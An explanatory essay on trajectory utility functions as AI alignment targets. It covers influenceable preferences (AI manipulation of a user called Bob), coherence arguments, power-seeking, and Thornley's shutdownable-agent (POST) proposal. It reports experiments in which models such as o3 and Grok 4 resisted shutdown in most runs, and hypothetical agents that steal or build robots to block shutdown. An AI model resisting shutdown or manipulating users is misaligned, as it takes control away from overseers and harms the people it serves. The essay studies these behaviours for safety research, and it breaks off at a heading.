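# Utility functions over whole trajectories as alignment targets, and the incentives they create

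## What is a utility function over a trajectory, and how does it select a policy?

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with what people want. It needs alignment targets, which are statements of what counts as doing well that are precise enough for a machine to optimise. One general form of target is a utility function over trajectories. A trajectory is the record of one run of a system from the first step to the last, and the utility function gives that record a single number, higher for better. The aligned system is then, by definition, the one whose behaviour gets the highest number on average.

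The choice of utility function matters most when an AI system changes the people it serves. A recommender system shapes its users' tastes while catering to them, and a chatbot can shift the opinions of the person who will later rate its answers. The record of a run includes these changes in tastes and opinions as well as the AI's actions, so a function that scores the record also scores ways of influencing people. Some quite natural functions give their highest score to runs in which the AI manipulates someone. Explaining why requires some decision theory.

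### The Markov decision process

The standard model of acting step by step is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates its parts with a thermostat set to hold a room at 70°F. The *state* is the current temperature. The *actions* are turning the heater on and turning it off. The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The room warms with the heater on and cools with it off, at rates the thermostat cannot change. The *reward function* assigns a number to a single step, here +1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

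"Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything from the past that is relevant to what happens next. This is less restrictive than it sounds because a modeller can always include more of the past in the state, as Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*.

A *policy*, π, is a rule for what the system does in each situation. "Heat whenever the room is below 70°F" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin at every step", since a policy may assign probabilities to actions. The *horizon*, H, is the number of steps over which we optimise the system's behaviour. It affects which policy is best, because an action that only has benefits later is useless on the last step. A policy for a finite horizon may therefore depend on the number of steps left as well as on the state.

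### Trajectories and expected utility

Running a policy for H steps produces a trajectory, ξ (the Greek letter xi). In an ordinary MDP it is the list of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on up to the final state. Chance plays a part, so one policy can produce many trajectories. The probability of any one of them is a product, with a factor for the starting state, one for each action and one for each transition:

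P(ξ | π) = P(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Suppose the room starts at 65°F. The heater adds two degrees per step when it works, but it fails one time in ten, and the room loses a degree in each step when the heater is off or fails. The policy is to heat whenever the room is below 70°F, the horizon is three steps, and U(ξ) counts the steps that end within two degrees of the target.

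With probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 the heater works every time. The room goes to 67, 69 and 71 degrees, which makes two comfortable steps. If only the third attempt fails (probability 0.081), the room ends at 68 and the count is still two. A single failure on the first attempt, or on the second, also has probability 0.081 and leaves one comfortable step. Runs with two or more failures have none. Weighting each count by its probability gives

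2 × 0.729 + 2 × 0.081 + 1 × 0.081 + 1 × 0.081 = 1.782.

This weighted average is the *expected utility* of the policy, E[U(ξ)]. Selecting a policy means working out the same figure for every available policy and keeping one with the highest:

π* ∈ argmax E[U(ξ)]

An optimal policy π* is one that maximises the expected value of U over the trajectories ξ that the policy itself produces. The formula uses "∈" (is a member of) instead of "=" because policies can tie. A thermostat that stops heating at 69°F also averages 1.782, since the room stays comfortable on the third step either way. A thermostat that heats on the first two steps and then stops regardless averages only 1.62, so it is not optimal.

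U is the only part of the formula that defines what counts as good or bad. If the room and heater stay the same but U also subtracts 2 for every step with the heater on, the best policy is never to heat. A comfortable step requires at least two heated steps, which subtract 4, while comfort adds at most 2 over the three steps.

For a small problem with known transition probabilities, a computer can find π* exactly. Murphy notes that the transitions are usually unknown, so engineers use reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error. Training produces at best an approximation of π*, but the optimal policy is still worth studying because training pushes the policy toward it.

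The usual justification for taking the average, rather than the worst case or the most likely one, is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, the agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Human preferences don't fit these conditions well. Lambert observes that the preferences researchers measure may not be transitive (a person can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A), and that the way a screen displays the options can alter the choice.

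Most work in reinforcement learning never writes U(ξ) at all. The usual objective is the sum of the rewards of the separate steps:

U(ξ) = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … (H terms in all)

Here R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. The sum is a special kind of trajectory utility that splits into a separate number for each step. The thermostat's count of comfortable steps is a sum of this kind. Murphy describes maximising expected summed reward as an instance of maximising expected utility. A common variant multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives fifteen steps from now counts for 0.86. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Each value of γ defines a different utility function over the same trajectories and may select a different policy.

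### Where the reward function comes from

Nobody knows how to write a reward function for "a helpful answer" by hand, as a designer can for a thermostat, so developers of language models estimate one from people's judgements.

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to fit a reward model, which scores any answer. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes annotators choosing between two candidate answers to a query. The reward model usually assumes that people pick the higher-scoring answer more reliably when the gap between the two scores is wider. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely,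 with a penalty for straying too far from the model's starting point. In the typical set-up, the MDP has a horizon of one step, with the query as the state and the whole answer as a single action. RLHF was central to ChatGPT's success and is now one part of a longer process called post-training.

Whether hand-written or learned, a single reward function stays the same for the whole run. Lambert traces this to the origins of the mathematics in control engineering, where a given state and action always receive the same reward. This works for something like a fuel bill, but people's preferences drift, sometimes even while an annotator is labelling examples.

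### When the person can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption of a fixed reward function. Their model is the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), and it has five parts:

- S, the set of states the outside world can be in;
- Θ, the set of cognitive states the person can be in;
- A, the set of actions open to the AI;
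- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′, given where both are now and what the AI does;
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for every cognitive state θ in Θ.

Because T covers the person as well as the world, the AI's actions can change how the person judges things. There is a reward function for each θ, so the same step can have several scores. Each R_θ also scores steps that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. This is realistic, since a man may have firm views, both when sober and when drunk, about what his friends should do with his car keys while he is drunk.

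Each entry in the trajectory now records the state of the world, the person's cognitive state and the AI's action, followed by the resulting world state and cognitive state. A policy can depend on the state of the world, the person's cognitive state and the time left.

The symbol θ stands for whatever in the person determines how they would score a step at that time. It includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, for a practical reason. Carroll and colleagues define R_θ informally as what the best available reward-learning method would produce if run on the person in that cognitive state, and existing methods pick up much besides preferences. They may infer a taste for clickbait from people's clicks, or a wish to lose from a weak chess player's moves. If someone who has just had breakfast turns down another, a crude method would infer that their reward function has changed.

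Carroll and colleagues think that satiation and changes of belief should generally not count as changes of reward. But they leave this open in their formalism, because separating such factors from preferences is very hard and any way of doing it involves value judgements.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that each person has one true reward function beneath these fluctuations for an AI to optimise. If one does exist, they argue, designers could learn it only by using a method that corrects for all the biases in human feedback, or by getting feedback from a person who has none. They expect neither to be available, so designers will have to deal with reward functions that at least appear to change.

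One could also raise the technical objection that the notation allows θ to be treated as part of the state, so that a single function R(s, θ, a, s′) covers every case and the DR-MDP becomes an ordinary MDP. But the modeller would still have to choose the reward for a step on which the person was in cognitive state θ. A modeller who uses the score the person would give at that moment has decided, without noticing, the contested question of which cognitive state's evaluation should count. The calculation would then leave out the sober man's opinion of his drunken evening, whereas separate functions R_θ represent both evaluations.

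### Bob and the conspiracy content

The smallest useful DR-MDP in Carroll and colleagues' paper involves Bob and an AI system that can show him conspiracy content. The outside world has only one state, so the calculations can ignore it. Bob has two cognitive states, natural and influenced, and starts in the natural one. At each step the AI either shows him the content or does nothing, and this choice alone determines his next state. Showing the content makes him influenced, and doing nothing makes him natural.

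| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's score | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob's score | −100 | +100 |

Each row applies to every step, including steps on which Bob is in the other state. Natural Bob gives −100 to conspiracy content even on days when he would already be a believer and want it, and influenced Bob wants the content shown even on days when he would no longer be a believer. Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers as plausible answers Bob would give in each state if asked to value each possibility. They suggest that a man with a low opinion of conspiracy theorists might object most strongly to being shown the content in the case where he had become one.

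Now let the AI follow the policy "always influence" for three steps. Bob is natural at the start of step one and influenced at the start of steps two and three. By natural Bob's scores throughout, the trajectory is worth

−100 − 100 − 100 = −300.

By influenced Bob's scores throughout, it is worth

100 + 100 + 100 = +300.

Both sums cover the same three steps, with the same content on the screen and the same changes in Bob. The totals for all the alternatives show that the worst available trajectory under one set of scores is the best under the other. The order of the actions doesn't affect either sum, so the eight possible sequences reduce to four cases.

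| Steps with conspiracy content | Total by natural Bob's scores | Total by influenced Bob's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +30 | −300 |
| 1 | −80 | −100 |
| 2 | −190 | +100 |
| 3 | −300 | +300 |

Each additional step of influence lowers natural Bob's total by 110 and raises influenced Bob's by 200. The optimal policy therefore never shows Bob the content if U(ξ) is natural Bob's total, but always shows it if U(ξ) is influenced Bob's total, starting at the first step, when Bob does not want it. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have.

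The numbers are round and extreme, but the reversal does not depend on their size. It occurs because the two Bobs prefer different actions. Each column uses only one Bob's scores, so it doesn't matter whether a point for natural Bob is worth the same as a point for influenced Bob. Dividing all of influenced Bob's scores by a thousand would not change the ranking in his column. Both columns do assume that the value of a run is the sum of the values of its steps, and some philosophers reject that assumption for a person's well-being over time.

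The table of scores treats its two rows alike, so it doesn't settle which Bob should do the scoring. Many people will feel that it should clearly be natural Bob, since influenced Bob exists only because the AI produced him. They may well be right, but that judgement comes from outside the model. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that once a model includes changes of preference, alignment is underdetermined until someone decides which of a person's evolving preferences should count. Whoever writes U(ξ) has to enter a score for every step, and can take it from natural Bob throughout, from influenced Bob throughout, or from whichever Bob is present at the time. That choice determines what the AI ought to do to Bob under this target.

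## What difference does it make to score whole trajectories, and not single steps or end states?

Bob's totals in the conspiracy example were sums of separate scores, one for each step. A trajectory utility doesn't have to be a sum. It can depend on the order of events, on whether the AI kept a promise it made ten steps earlier, or on how Bob arrived at his final beliefs. This affects both what a target can express and what an AI that maximises it has reason to do.

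### From trajectory utilities to ordinary rewards

On paper, a simple construction turns any trajectory utility into an ordinary reward function. Replace the state with the whole history so far,

h_t = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_t),

and include the person's cognitive states if the model has them. Each action extends the history by one entry, with the same probabilities as before. The new process is Markov because each "state" contains everything that has happened. Now set the reward to zero on every step except the last, and on the last step pay the utility of the completed history. The rewards of a run add up to

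0 + 0 + … + 0 + U(ξ) = U(ξ),

so the expected total reward of any policy equals its expected utility, and the same policies are optimal. Carroll and colleagues treat a DR-MDP with a chosen U(ξ) as an ordinary MDP in this way, and note that the history may have to go into the state.

The problem with the new state space is its size. In Bob's world the AI's choices determine everything else, so the number of complete histories doubles with each step, from 8 for three steps to more than a billion for thirty. Learning also gets harder, because the AI receives one score for all thirty actions and can't tell from it which ones helped. Engineers therefore prefer small states and frequent rewards, but these can't express some preferences.

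### A preference that no Markov reward expresses

Suppose an AI has to write the same word twice in a document, and can spell it "colour" or "color" each time. The reader only cares that the two spellings match, so U(ξ) is 1 for a matching pair and 0 for a mixed one. If the state doesn't record the first spelling, a Markov reward has to give "colour" the same value, b, on both occasions, and likewise give "color" the same value, a, on both.

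| Document | What the reader wants | Sum of Markov rewards |
|---|---|---|
| colour, colour | 1 | 2b |
| color, color | 1 | 2a |
| colour, color | 0 | a + b |
| color, colour | 0 | a + b |

The two matching documents have a combined total of 2a + 2b, and so do the two mixed ones. The matching documents therefore can't both score higher than the two mixed ones, whatever a and b are. Discounting the second step or using different rewards for the first and second words doesn't change this, because the combined totals are still equal.

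A designer could rank b above a. The AI would then always write "colour", which produces a matching document, so a good policy would still be optimal under the wrong ranking. But if the user writes the first word and spells it "color", the same reward makes the AI write "colour", and the spellings no longer match. This is easy to fix, since the state only has to include the first spelling. Adding only the relevant piece of history is often enough, but designers have to know in advance which piece that is.

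*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies this limitation in general for three ways of stating a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. For each, it shows that there are tasks no Markov reward captures. It also gives efficient algorithms that determine whether a reward exists for a given task and construct one if it does.

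*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample with a different cause. Two policies take the same action in the starting state, so neither ever reaches a second state, where they would act differently. No Markov reward can rank one above the other. Putting the history into the state doesn't help, because both policies produce the same trajectories. A utility function over trajectories therefore can't represent a preference about how an AI would behave in an emergency that never happens.

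Preferences about time can also require a memory. Suppose an AI hands out one treat per step, worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Ben, and the target adds up their discounted totals. Ann's discount factor is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.9. On the first step, a treat adds 3 if it goes to Ann and 1 if it goes to Ben. Five steps later, it adds about 0.09 for Ann and 0.59 for Ben, so the best choice has switched from Ann to Ben though only the time has changed. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) contains an impossibility theorem for combinations of this kind. The problem could also arise with one person who is more patient in some cognitive states than in others, if the target combines the evaluations they make in those states.

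### What trajectory utilities can't express

In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying an objective, including trajectory utilities ("functions from trajectories to reals"). One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They compare whole rankings because training often fails to find the best policy, and then the ranking of the remaining policies matters.

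Trajectory utilities rank fairly high in this comparison of expressiveness. They can express discounted Markov rewards and formulas of temporal logic, which are either true or false of a trajectory, such as "the AI never does this before it has done that". They are exactly as expressive as a formalism that adds up ordinary rewards and then applies an arbitrary function to the total. The proof uses rewards that give every trajectory a different total, so the function can map each total to that trajectory's utility. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that this equivalence depends on allowing functions of any shape, which reduces its practical significance. They also consider arbitrary trajectory utilities generally intractable to optimise.

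Some rankings are still out of reach. Suppose someone wants a good outcome to happen with a probability of at least one half, and doesn't care about any improvement beyond that. Policy A achieves it with probability 0.4, B with 0.6 and C with 0.9, so B and C should tie and both should beat A. Let u be the utility of success and v the utility of failure. A tie between B and C requires

0.6u + 0.4v = 0.9u + 0.1v,

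which holds only if u = v. But then A ties with them as well. The requirement concerns the probability of success, and no single trajectory contains that probability.

Subramani and colleagues connect this to the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which implies that any preference a trajectory utility can't represent must violate one of the theorem's conditions. They leave open whether this counts against the preference or the conditions. Thresholds are common in safety rules, so it would be odd to dismiss them all as irrational. Some targets that compare an AI's policy with doing nothing also can't be expressed as trajectory utilities.

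### Does having a utility over histories predict anything?

Trajectory utilities are so flexible that we learn very little about a system from the fact that it maximises one. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this point in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. Coherence arguments hold that an agent which departs from expected utility theory must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Some people had concluded from these arguments that advanced AI will probably pursue goals. Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function, including behaviour that nobody would describe as pursuing a goal.

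Suppose a broken thermostat switches the heater on, off and on again regardless of the temperature. If U(ξ) is 1 when the record contains exactly those actions and 0 otherwise, the thermostat maximises expected utility. The same method works for any policy that doesn't randomise, by assigning 1 to a trajectory if every action in it is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also grants that any observed history is consistent with coherence, since the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history highest.

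Utility functions over end states rule out more behavior than utility functions over whole trajectories. Suppose a man swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a cherry, and the cherry for the original apple, paying a penny each time. If his utility depends only on his final possessions, and he prefers more money, he would have done better not to trade. But he may simply enjoy trading, and a utility function over the whole history can include that. The coherence argument therefore works only with some limit on what a utility function can depend on.

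*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence arguments give a push towards goal-directed behaviour even if they don't logically guarantee it. Another reply is that nobody would build a machine that values "on, off, on" for its own sake, and that simple utility functions are more likely to arise than contrived ones. This is reasonable, but it relies on facts about what developers build and what training produces, which don't come from the coherence theorems.

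Shah's point is a weaker objection to U(ξ) as an alignment target, because designers choose the function first and the behaviour follows from it. But it still means that knowing an AI maximises some trajectory utility isn't enough to tell whether it will manipulate people, which depends on the particular function.

### Power and shutdown

The best-known attempt at a more general prediction is about power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes an example that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. An agent's first move takes it to a room on the left, a room on the right, or a permanent shutdown state. Only the rooms offer further choices. Averaged over many possible reward functions, the optimal choice tends to avoid states that lead only back to themselves, because entering one prevents the agent from reaching any other state. Turner and colleagues conjectured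 that when an agent hardly discounts the future, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

Suppose there are ten possible end states. Shutdown is one of them, and the agent can reach any of the other nine by staying on. If the utility of each state is an independent random draw from the same distribution, shutdown has the highest utility one time in ten, so the agent does better by staying on nine times in ten.

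With utilities over trajectories, whether agents tend to avoid shutdown depends on what the history records. Suppose an agent first allows or blocks shutdown and, if it stays on, makes three two-way choices. Blocking shutdown leads to eight possible histories. If shutdown ends the record, allowing it leads to only one, so a random utility function ranks shutdown highest one time in nine. But an MDP usually represents "off" as a state in which every action leads back to the same state. If the history records these useless actions, there are also eight possible histories with shutdown, and a random utility function is equally likely to rank either choice highest. The tendency to avoid shutdown disappears because most of these functions reward arbitrary sequences of actions, like the function for the broken thermostat.

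Training doesn't draw utility functions at random, so neither count predicts how trained systems will behave. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) raises this objection to a related argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that gives optimal behaviour on the states it visited in training. If one of these functions favours shutdown in some new state, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent could keep returning to produces a function that favours staying on, given little enough discounting. Both functions fit the training data, and more such states allow more swaps, so most of the functions that fit oppose shutdown.

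Thorstad replies that learned behaviour carries over to new cases. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably leave an unattended albino snake alone, however many other things they could do with it. He accepts that generalisation is imperfect but thinks the assumption of equal likelihood fits current systems badly.

Scoring whole trajectories lets a designer penalize how an AI reaches an end state. Suppose an AI could reach the same end state by letting its operators overrule it or by tricking them. A utility function over trajectories can give the run with the trick a lower score, while one over end states must score both runs equally unless the trick leaves a trace in the end state.

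This matters for a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed. One condition is that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did about the button. An agent that cares about obeying people would violate this condition. Thorstad compares such an agent to his dog, which would rather eat something foul than drop it, but drops it when told to. He adds that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, so an agent that cares about avoiding harm has a second reason to comply.

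Such an agent is difficult to train. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, points out that what counts as resisting shutdown depends on what people want. An AI that avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that avoids it by satisfying its user is not. A path penalty for resistance would have to capture this difference, which is much the same problem as writing a good target.

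### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley's alternative doesn't require a definition of resistance. He proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST), where a trajectory's length is the number of steps before shutdown. Such an agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but lacks a preference between any two of different lengths. Preference is defined here by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X when it can have either, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

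An agent that cares only about paperclips could prefer five paperclips to four when both trajectories have two steps, but have no preference between a two-step trajectory with five paperclips and a three-step trajectory with a thousand, or a million. No single utility function U(ξ) can represent these preferences. It would have to give both three-step trajectories the same utility as the two-step one, and so the same utility as each other, even though the agent prefers the one with a million paperclips. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that the agent needs a separate ranking for each trajectory length.

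Thornley argues that such an agent need not choose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown, because real choices are gambles. An agent that resists may fail, and an agent that complies may still be left running, so each option gives some probability to each trajectory length. He then argues that a competent agent won't give anything up to change the odds between things it has no preference between, just as someone happy to let a wheel choose their ice cream won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. From this he derives a condition called Neutrality, under which the agent never makes a sacrifice to shift probability from one length to another. More exactly, if both options can lead to the same lengths, and one is at least as good given each length and better given some length, the agent always chooses it.

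In his main example, the paperclip agent knows its operators want to shut it down. Resisting gives it one fewer paperclip on the first step but makes a second step much more likely.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of shutdown after one step | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Paperclips in that case | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of shutdown after two steps | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Paperclips in that case | 3 | 2 |
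| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length. Allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip in both cases, so it allows shutdown, even though its goal has nothing to do with human welfare. Thornley thinks the argument should apply in almost all situations, because resistance almost always uses up time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goal. An agent might still block its off switch by accident, for instance by building a factory on top of it, so he suggests providing several off switches.

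Neutrality doesn't settle every choice, so Thornley adds conditions under which the agent calculates the expected utility given each trajectory length and adds the results, ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose one investment pays $1 now and nothing later, and another pays nothing now and $3 later. If a dollar counts equally at both lengths, the totals are 1 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent takes the long-term investment. It behaves like someone who is certain that they can't affect when they will die, and who would still save money.

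### The experiments

To train this behaviour, Thornley and colleagues let an agent play the same small game many times in a row without any memory of earlier rounds. They reduce its reward for lengths that it has already chosen often. In round i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier rounds with the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could have collected at that length. Take λ = 0.9 and two possible lengths. After four long rounds in a row, the multiplier for a fifth long round is 0.9² = 0.81, while for a short round it is 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23. The agent would do well to alternate, but it can't tell the rounds apart. The best it can do is randomise over lengths and collect as much as possible at whichever length it gets.

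In the first tests, simple agents moved around a grid with coins and a button that delayed shutdown. Agents trained with a conventional reward learned to press the button almost every time. Agents trained with the new reward pressed it about half the time, and collected the best available coin whether or not they pressed it.

Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended this to neural networks and tested them on new grids. They measured neutrality by how randomly the agents chose between trajectory lengths, with 1 meaning an even split between two lengths. Agents trained with two standard learning algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77. Their share of the coins available at their chosen length was also 11% and 18% larger than that of conventionally trained agents. Cullen and colleagues hadn't expected this, and suggest that random choice helps to prevent overfitting.

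They then fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts. Each prompt offered a good and a bad option at each of two lengths. One set of test prompts had the same form. In another set, the model could make a later shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score at each length, which raised its expected score overall.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
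|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the longer trajectory | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Mean probability of paying to delay shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of prompts where paying is the likeliest choice | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

The second and third rows matter most, because the training prompts never involved paying to change the odds. The models generalised in the direction Thornley's theory predicts, but only part of the way. A fully neutral model would never pay, but Qwen still gave paying an average probability of 30%. Control prompts also showed that Llama had become reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so cost nothing or was better at every trajectory length. Cullen and colleagues measured the probabilities of labelled answers to short questions, which is very different from observing a capable agent at work. They plan to test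 more complex agents and environments.

### Objections to the proposal

Neutral agents can be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that manages a user's money can work for $1 or steal $2. If it is still running on the next step, it earns another $100. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works and a 1% chance if it steals. Expected earnings are $100 for working and $3 for stealing. But stealing earns one dollar more at each trajectory length, so the neutral agent steals. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the law, which they couldn't do with an agent that resisted. That helps if the first theft is small and someone notices it.

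Thorstad thinks the loss in performance is more general. He compares the neutral agent to a man who argues that he shouldn't pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be richer if he doesn't pay. The man ignores the fact that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent likewise ignores its own influence on how long it will run, and Thorstad shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large if more steps allow it to collect more coins. Thornley had already answered a similar comparison. The tax dodger makes a mistake because he would rather pay and stay free than keep his money and go to jail, whereas the agent has no such preference between longer and shorter trajectories. This shows that the agent isn't irrational, but the user may still care a great deal about the extra steps.

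Whether that drawback is worth accepting depends partly on how much AI systems resist shutdown. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. A prompt telling them to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction cut its rate to 2%. Thorstad sees this mostly as a case for clear instructions. But the models date from 2025 and the task was harmless, so the results are weak evidence about how more capable agents would behave with more at stake.

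The guarantee itself also has gaps. An agent may arrange in advance for something else to resist shutdown on its behalf. Thornley describes an agent that can build a robot before a coin toss, and the robot will block shutdown only if the toss gives the agent a chance to earn more money. Given a late shutdown, the agent's expected earnings are $2.50 without the robot and $3.33 with it, because the robot makes profitable runs a larger share of the long ones. Given an early shutdown, its expected earnings are the same either way, so it builds the robot. Thornley expects such schemes to be rare because they require a binding commitment and usually involve giving something up. Cullen and colleagues also accept that POST alone doesn't guarantee that an agent won't create other agents that resist shutdown. They argue that exact copies would be neutral too, and that a neutral agent wouldn't sacrifice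 anything to hide what it was doing.

Thornley notes that a similar condition could help wherever designers want an AI to have preferences within each of several contexts but none between them. A person's cognitive states are a natural choice for these contexts. An AI that compared trajectories only when the person's cognitive states developed the same way in both would seem to have no motive to give anything up to change them. In Bob's case, though, the AI's choice fixes his next cognitive state with certainty, so his cognitive states develop differently under any two different sequences of actions. The AI would therefore have no preferences at all, and would decide at random whether to show him conspiracy content.

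## Which version of a changing person should do the scoring?

An AI that decides at random whether to show Bob conspiracy content is no use to him, so a designer has to choose whose scores the AI should maximise. The choice would make no difference if natural Bob and influenced Bob both wanted the AI not to show the content, even if they disagreed about much else.

Carroll and colleagues call a policy *optimal with respect to θ* if it maximises the expected total of a single reward function, R_θ, over the whole run:

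π*_θ ∈ argmax E[R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ(s₁, a₁, s₂) + …] (H terms in all)

The subscript stays the same at every step, even while the person's own cognitive state changes.

Bob's case is normatively ambiguous because no policy is optimal with respect to both of his cognitive states. His scores could differ between the two states without creating this ambiguity. For example, if influenced Bob gave −100 to everything, all policies, including never showing him the content, would tie under his scores, so any policy that was optimal with respect to his other state would be optimal with respect to both.

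It can be unclear which version of a person should do the scoring even when nobody has deceived them. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and order her some fast food. It is unclear whether the assistant should follow her earlier instruction or her later one.

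### Diana and the personal trainer

Most people feel sure of the answer in Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues' next example is meant to show that this confidence doesn't come from anything in the formal model. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which makes her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but when she is energised she wants them, even for times when she will be tired and will resent them.

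| | AI does nothing | AI acts (shows content, or nudges) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob, or tired Diana | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob, or energised Diana | −100 | +100 |

The two cases differ only in their names. The scores are the same, and so are the transitions, since acting always produces the second state and doing nothing always produces the first. Yet many people who side with natural Bob will side with energised Diana, because they think she is closer to the person Diana wants to be.

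Any rule based only on the mathematical structure must treat the two cases alike. Using the scores of the state the person starts in protects Bob but leaves Diana on the couch. Using the scores of the state that the AI's action produces gets Diana moving but turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Averaging the rows, or picking the row with the larger numbers, also gives one answer for both. Carroll and colleagues call this *unidentifiability*, meaning that even if there is a correct way to resolve each case, nobody can work it out from the structure alone.

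The argument depends on the two verdicts differing, which someone could deny. Diana may have good reasons for wanting to be left in peace, and Carroll and colleagues accept that nudging her risks being paternalistic. A reader could consistently leave both Bob and Diana alone, but would then have to reject every other case of welcome influence with the same structure, probably including some tutoring and therapy. Asking Diana afterwards whether she was glad of the nudge doesn't help much, since she may approve only because the nudge changed her values, as Pettigrew (2022) points out in *Nudging for changing selves*.

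### Did the description leave something out?

The obvious reply is that Bob's and Diana's cases seem identical only because the model omits important differences. Conspiracy theories are mostly false, exercise is mostly good for people, and Diana presumably chose to install a personal trainer, whereas Bob never asked for a conspiracy feed. If the state recorded these facts, the two problems would no longer have the same structure.

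Carroll and colleagues grant that their result depends partly on an incomplete description. They reply, mainly on practical grounds, that it would be very hard to collect everything morally relevant from people as rewards, and that a real system could quite plausibly learn similar rewards for cases that call for opposite treatment. On social media, any choice of content will influence the user somehow, perhaps towards a hobby or a political party, and a designer can't examine each case in advance.

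The reply does succeed against a stronger reading of the argument. A trajectory records which cognitive states occurred, so a designer can write a U(ξ) that uses natural Bob's scores for Bob and energised Diana's for Diana. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about simple examples. The argument still rules out a general formula that spares the designer from making that judgement. Adding a missing fact to the state, such as "this content is false", helps only if U(ξ) also gives less weight to preferences that rest on falsehoods, and somebody has to decide that it should.

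### One reward function with θ in the state

Putting θ into the state does not avoid the decision, because the modeller still has to choose whose score each step receives, and even a single step can have two candidates. When the AI first shows Bob the content, he is natural before the step and influenced after it. The step is worth −100 by one state's scores and +100 by the other's, but a single function can assign it only one number.

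### A true preference underneath

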